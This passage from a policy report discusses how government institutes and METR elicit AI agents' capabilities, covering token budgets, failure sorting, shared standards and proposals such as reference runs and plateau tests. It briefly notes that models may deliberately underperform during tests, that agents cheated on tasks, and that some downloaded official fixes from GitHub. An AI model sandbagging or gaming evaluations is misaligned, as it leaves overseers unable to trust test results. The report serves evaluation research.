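| Spurious | The agent refuses, or submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it on practice tasks, or treat it as spurious |
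| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then let remaining failures stand |

METR advised evaluators to work through the main causes of failure on a practice set before running the final test. At the end, they would declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR admitted that this falls short of proof, because if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring large gains within a week. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

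METR has continued to sort failed attempts in its later work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it read failed attempts, found seven problematic tasks and removed them, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR noted that this method is biased because it looked for faults only in failed attempts.

METR's current recommendations rely much less on a single capability score. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would assess whole companies, using real-world impacts, extrapolated trends and information from the companies as well as capability tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks developers for evidence about internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up AI research. These recommendations concern what a company's own agents might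 do rather than what an outside attacker could get out of a model. METR still tests individual models, most recently Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

Fine-tuning gives further support to a finding of no dangerous capability, if the tester has the access to do it. A model that still fails after training on worked examples is less likely to succeed with just a better prompt. But Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have better examples than the tester, such as a private database of software flaws, and that the training can go badly. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability during a test, which would make failure even weaker evidence of inability.

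The last kind of support is a safety margin. The tester sets the alarm level well below the level of danger, so that a model can be more capable than its score indicates without being dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but argues that developers need a large margin because later scaffolds might make a system dangerous.

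METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a safety margin far larger than any known fault in the elicitation. Removing the broken tasks, or counting cheating as success, raised the estimated time horizon by about an hour at most. METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models by April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it considered even 20 hours too short to pose the catastrophic risks in question. By June 2026, however, METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with an interval reaching 40 hours, so the uncertainty now extended well past 20. *Safety Cases* similarly rates inability arguments as weak for more advanced systems, because such systems will probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

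### Testing for more than an attacker could do

Testers can also overstate the danger. A team of specialists might spend months on a scaffold, run ten attempts with 100 million tokens allowed for each, and announce that the model can carry out an attack because one attempt worked. Few criminals could match that effort. If governments treat every such result as an emergency, they will delay useful models for no benefit, and people may stop listening to the institutes.

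METR has found that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI made them little or no more productive. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents achieve in practice. The same score can be too low because of a bad scaffold and too high because the environment was tidy and undefended, and it is often unclear which error is larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that chemical and biological evaluations may under- or overestimate the risk.

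The usual reply is to match the elicitation to a stated type of attacker. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames evaluation as asking what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. The ceiling $C$ then becomes a maximum over $G_a$, the set-ups that attacker $a$ could put together. For an amateur, $G_a$ might contain free scaffolds, a few hundred dollars of tokens and no fine-tuning, while for a state it contains nearly everything. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers but require the best available methods, including fine-tuning, for the most capable. An institute that follows this approach can report that an amateur with a certain budget failed, which is a narrower claim than "no dangerous capability" but can be checked by other institutes.

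Developers don't always explain why their elicitation methods would match the efforts of the attackers they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this criterion. The framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but doesn't give this explanation.

Matching has a limit, because $G_a$ grows over time. When token prices halve, the same money buys twice as many tokens. For the hypothetical model that gained 5.4 points per doubling, an eightfold fall in prices would add about 16 points to an amateur's success rate, with no change in the model or the amateur's skill. $G_a$ also grows as better scaffolds spread. If one skilled person publishes a good hacking agent, every amateur who downloads it immediately moves up a tier.

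Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses testing with "bounding adversaries", which are stand-ins at least as dangerous as the people or models they represent. A developer can probably find such a stand-in for a known group of users, but not for the whole machine-learning research community, which can keep improving an open model for years. Redwood Research suggests forecasting those improvements and repeating the elicitation as methods advance.

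Repeated testing is most useful when someone can act on the result. If a retest finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model, so a negative finding only has to hold until the next test. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open model, so a negative finding has to hold for as long as people have those copies, even as tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve.

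## Attempts to agree minimum standards for agentic testing

A finding of no dangerous capability depends on how hard the tester tried, so governments that want to rely on one another's findings need to agree on how much effort is enough. So far they have agreed mostly on what testers should report. A tester who follows the Network's two shared documents should report whether the agent had 2 million tokens or 50 million, but neither document sets a minimum number of tokens for a result to count.

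### UK AISI's checklist

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute described a checklist that its Science of Evaluations team had spent two months on, to standardise how its research teams run elicitation experiments. Under the checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They report results in a common format, including attempts that brought no improvement, so that colleagues don't repeat them. They also fix egregious failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly and try to exhaust the prompt techniques that could raise the score.

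"Exhaust" comes closest to a minimum standard, but it is hard to apply because one researcher may run out of ideas after three prompts and another after thirty, and both can honestly tick the box. UK AISI's summary of the checklist gives no token budget, number of scaffolds or amount of staff time. It describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

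The checklist is an internal standard, but UK AISI argued that people working on AI safety, security and capabilities need shared elicitation practices, common tools and places to exchange results. It has since released more of its methods in a guide, which *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* introduces.

### What the Network has agreed

Network members met in San Diego in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute published their points of agreement in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should state what elicitation they did for each evaluation, explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results, and give uncertainty estimates. They also agreed that evaluators should check quality even with few resources, for instance by analysing transcripts. This last principle resembles a minimum standard, but it does not specify how many transcripts a tester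 should read.

The members left open which measures testers with limited money and time should prioritize, including in elicitation. They agreed that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but had not settled on the best way to do so. An AI system is a model together with the software around it, so the category includes agents.

The Network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The document excludes "Agentic evaluations, which assess AI agent performance", including tests of tool use and of long tasks. The Network says its practices "apply to many agentic evaluations as well", but it refers readers to other documents for scaffold design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability. Two of the four documents it recommends are NIST's draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, and METR's example protocol.

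Several of the shared practices are still useful for agents. Evaluators should document every change they make during elicitation, including settings they tried and discarded. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all test settings. A second institute could use these logs to apply its own scoring rule or a smaller token limit to the first institute's attempts without rerunning the model.

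The most specific rule concerns which tasks a tester may use for tuning. As a starting point, the Network suggests a three-way split:

- 2 to 5 items for manual experiments;
- 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at during tuning.

This suits a benchmark with thousands of questions better than one with a few dozen long tasks. It leaves 8 to 12 of Cybench's 40 tasks for the final score. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never the other half, a score from 12 tasks estimates its performance on similar tasks with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 8 for all 40. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. It also tells evaluators to make and document their own splits where a benchmark has none, so two institutes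 could follow the guidance and publish Cybench scores from entirely different tasks.

Another practice is to check whether a model is being served correctly by comparing its results on the small experimental set with the developer's published score. A set this small can reveal only large faults. Suppose a fault cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%. On five questions, the faulty copy will still get at least four right about a third of the time.

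The Network suggests turning off internet access where it isn't essential, to stop models from looking up answers. But a lack of internet access may have made some tasks in the 2025 joint exercise unsolvable, so testers have to find out which tasks need it before turning it off.

The Network's definition of elicitation also helps explain why the guidance sets no general minimum. Under that definition, evaluators should bring out a model's abilities to the level relevant to their objective, which may be less than the most the model can do. An evaluator with a modest objective can therefore stop early and still follow the guidance.

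### Advice from France, Canada and Singapore

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises posts that three members wrote about the open questions. France's institute advises testers with few resources to establish first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it. It then suggests starting with light tests and testing in more depth if these show a signal.

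This is sensible advice on spending money, but a light test can miss the signal. The hypothetical model from earlier succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a tester makes one attempt at each of ten tasks, and the chance of success is the same each time, the model fails all ten 60% of the time with the small budget and 3% of the time with the large one. A tester who screens with short attempts will often stop before running the tests that would have found something. Screening a few tasks with a large budget would be safer.

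Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods. It would withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological weapons, and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Most elicitation settings can be published under this approach, because knowing a token limit or a number of attempts gives an attacker little help. But publishing a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking could help attackers, while withholding it leaves other institutes unable to reproduce the score.

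Singapore's institute recommends testing agents in realistic environments and measuring both their results and how they reached them. A realistic environment suits tests of ordinary use, but in a test of misuse, the tester still has to decide whose set-up to imitate.

### NIST's draft and METR's protocol

CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 for comment on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary and cover agents as well as language models. Researchers at Princeton University list its design principles as comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation, the draft's term for elicitation. A short run in a shared scaffold can satisfy comparability and cost control, but performance optimisation may take weeks of work, so testers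 have to choose between them based on the evaluation's objective.

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons welcomed the draft's treatment of scaffolds, stopping conditions and agent budgets, which can limit tokens, time or cost. Princeton's researchers say the draft emphasises documenting test settings. Such documentation would have answered several questions raised in earlier sections, such as how many attempts CAISI made per task, but it would not have established how many CAISI should make.

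Besides documentation, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to require repeated runs (they use five per task). They also wanted testers to vary the wording of prompts, the format of data and the condition of the equipment, for instance by making a tool time out on purpose. They argued that agents often cope well with real faults but fail when the same request is worded differently. They also asked NIST to warn that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

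The Box Commons objected that the draft doesn't cover tests used for certification or the needs of readers without technical training. It expects regulators and insurers to rely increasingly on test results. If it is right, many testers will be working for clients who want to pass the tests.

CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received, so there may be other objections. There appears to be no final version of the guideline, and the Network's July guidance still cites the initial draft. NIST has published a companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, which uses results from 22 models on three question sets, none of which is an agent test.

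METR (2024) published its example protocol in March 2024, more than two years before the Network recommended it. METR warns that the protocol would miss some dangers, such as a model that helps someone create a pandemic by giving advice or technical insights. An institute worried about biological weapons needs a different protocol, although METR thinks its elicitation advice could help with any test of capability.

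That advice sets the most concrete minimum in any of these documents. For trade-off failures (such as running out of tokens through over-careful checking), METR lets evaluators stop once they have made a reasonable effort on practice tasks to fix at least the five most important types. The minimum is an amount of work, so it adjusts to the model. A newer model will have a different top five, which the evaluator has to look for again. The weakness is that evaluators can define a type of failure broadly or narrowly. An evaluator who counts all tool problems as one type has more to fix than one who lists five minor formatting errors separately.

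### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to model developers that choose to sign it. It has more force than the other documents because signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. As the Network notes in its guidance, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

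These three requirements differ in how well they catch weak elicitation. Reproducibility hardly catches it, since a poor scaffold can give the same low score every time. Internal validity means roughly that the result comes from what the test is meant to measure, so it should rule out a score of zero caused by a missing file. External validity gives a regulator the best grounds for objecting to a small token budget. If real attackers can use 50 million tokens, a failure at 2.5 million is poor evidence about what they could do. But none of the requirements sets a numerical threshold, so the regulator would have to make that argument case by case.

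The table compares the documents by whom they address and what comes closest to a minimum for elicitation in each.

| Document | For whom | Closest thing to a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| METR's protocol and guidelines, 2024 | any evaluator, voluntary | fix the five most important types of failure |
| UK AISI's checklist, July 2025 | UK AISI's own researchers | exhaust useful prompt techniques |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | companies that sign | show validity and reproducibility |
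| NIST AI 800-2 draft, January 2026 | any evaluator, voluntary | document the settings |
| Network principles, February 2026 | any evaluator, voluntary | check quality even with few resources |
| Network guidance, July 2026 | outside evaluators, voluntary | tune and report on separate tasks |

### Developments since July 2026

In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In the same month, NIST opened another draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which starts from the observation that requirements and test methods vary widely between applications.

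In September, six companies signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test.

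The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from earlier that month with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to use several independent evaluation organisations and to let them publish their methods and terms of access. These conditions concern who does the testing and how openly, so a tester could meet them with a tiny token budget. But the letter also asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ. If companies agree, the public could see many more comparisons between pipelines than the few governments have produced.

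The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next best practices. Its July announcement mentions no new joint exercise.

### Why a minimum is hard to set

The best settings change faster than institutions can agree on them. In July 2025, the Network's exercise suggested that 1 million tokens were enough for its two agents. By November, UK AISI had models whose performance kept improving up to 50 million tokens, so a rule based on the July result would have been out of date within four months.

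The Network's July guidance still referred to NIST's document as a draft. Nine months is not a long time for a guideline, but by UK AISI's slower estimate, the time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, so nearly twice in that time. If token needs scale with task length to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, the budget that suits frontier tasks grows by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.8 over nine months. A minimum expressed in tokens would need frequent revision or a formula that raises it automatically.

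The institutes also differ in what they can afford. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on ExploitBench alone, before any engineering work. Smaller members of the Network may be unable to meet a minimum standard based on what Britain can afford, but if the Network sets a minimum that every member can afford, a failed attack at that level will be only weak evidence that the agent is incapable of it.

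Access to the models is equally uneven. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. If an institute has only the public version, the model may refuse, and extra tokens won't fix that. CAISI could easily follow a rule that testers must remove refusals, but some of its partners couldn't. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified environments, and it can't freely share those results.

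Keeping tasks private makes for better tests but makes results harder to compare. Scale, a company that builds tests for governments, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. Scale has an obvious interest in saying so, but agents in Liu and Han's experiment downloaded official fixes from GitHub, which shows that the problem is real. If two institutes keep their tasks secret even from each other, however, they can't check each other's scores.

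Instead of sharing tasks, one institute could send its scaffold and settings to another, which would run them on its private tasks and return the scores. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a similar scheme that NIST has started for models. NIST tests them on hidden datasets with common scoring, beginning with models that handle images and text. Testers usually find under-elicitation by reading transcripts, but an agent's transcripts reveal the tasks, so the testing institute would have to withhold them. The institute that sent the scaffold would then get a score without being able to see why its agent failed.

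Evaluators can also treat a minimum standard as a target. If a rule required at least 10 million tokens per attempt, a company that wanted a reassuring result could stop at exactly 10 million and say it had met the standard. In UK AISI's March 2026 study, stopping there would have missed the roughly 8% of tasks that models solved only with more tokens. A government institute has less reason to want a low score, but one that is short of money also has a reason to stop at the minimum. If the standard named a scaffold, developers could also train their models to do well in it, which would make the test less representative of what an attacker would do.

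Standards based on disclosure avoid some of these problems, but they work only if institutes publish. AP reports that the US institute has stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why.

### A common reference run

One design would let every institute keep its own methods. Each would first run the model in the same reference pipeline, with identical tasks, scaffold, prompts, token limit, attempts and scoring. It would then do its best with its own set-up on the same tasks and publish both scores. Call them $S^{\text{ref}}$ and $S^{\text{best}}$. The difference between two institutes' best scores splits into

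$$S_1^{\text{best}} - S_2^{\text{best}} = \left(S_1^{\text{ref}} - S_2^{\text{ref}}\right) + (E_1 - E_2)$$

where $E_i = S_i^{\text{best}} - S_i^{\text{ref}}$ is what institute $i$ gained from its own elicitation.

In a hypothetical example, one institute scores 22% in the reference run and 45% at its best, and a second scores 21% and 30%. Their best scores differ by 15 points, of which 1 comes from the reference run and 14 from elicitation. The second institute therefore knows that it should improve its scaffold or prompts. If the reference scores had been far apart, the institutes would look for a fault in the hosting or the environment instead.

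The reference run would usually need public tasks, and models may have seen the answers. A small gain from elicitation could mean that the institute made little effort, or that the reference scaffold already suited the model. The reference run would also become outdated. When the Network replaced it, institutes could test a few models on both the old and new versions, much as statisticians compare the old and new baskets of goods when they update a price index. Otherwise, a change in scores could come from either the models or the new pipeline.

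### A required budget sweep

Another option is to require a capability curve instead of a single score. The tester runs each attempt up to the largest token budget it can afford and reports the success rate at agreed points, such as 1, 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens. The same runs provide the results at smaller budgets with almost no extra computation. An institute that can afford only 10 million tokens per attempt can still compare its results with a better-funded partner's at every agreed point up to 10 million. The partner's results beyond that point show how much the first institute might have missed.

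For this to work, the institutes need comparable token counts. CAISI's weighted tokens and an ordinary total can differ by a factor of 20 or more on the same attempt. The institutes wouldn't have to agree on one definition if each published the number of tokens the model wrote, the number it read for the first time and the number it read including repeats. Anyone could then calculate either total. These figures reveal very little about a private task.

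A budget sweep can show that a budget was too small, but it doesn't correct for a poor scaffold, which can lower scores at every budget. It also doesn't make results comparable between institutes that used different tasks.

### A plateau test

UK AISI's plan for minimum informative budgets uses a similar idea to the plateau test, in which a low score is evidence of a model's limits only once more compute stops improving it. A plateau test doesn't rely on a fixed token count that could become outdated, because the required budget rises as models become able to make use of more tokens.

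The rule would be demanding. All ten models in UK AISI's capture-the-flag results were still improving at 50 million tokens, so all of those tests would have been inconclusive. Proving a plateau also takes more attempts than institutes usually make. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 71 tasks, and none of the 355 attempts succeeds in the second half of the token budget. The true gain from the last doubling of the budget could still be as high as 0.84 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

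McFadyen and colleagues' threshold for weak growth is 1 point per tenfold increase. To rule out a larger gain, the tester would need about 994 attempts with no late success, or 14 per task. At UK AISI's average of $10 per run, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, which the larger institutes could afford for an important decision. A single late success would raise the number of attempts needed.

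The greater weakness is that poor elicitation makes the standard easier to meet, because an agent that loses its notes or repeats a failed plan plateaus early. An institute with a bad scaffold could therefore meet the standard sooner and more cheaply than one with a good scaffold. A plateau should count only if the institute's scaffold does at least as well as the reference run. Ideally, the same set-up would also have already brought out the dangerous capability in a model known to have it.
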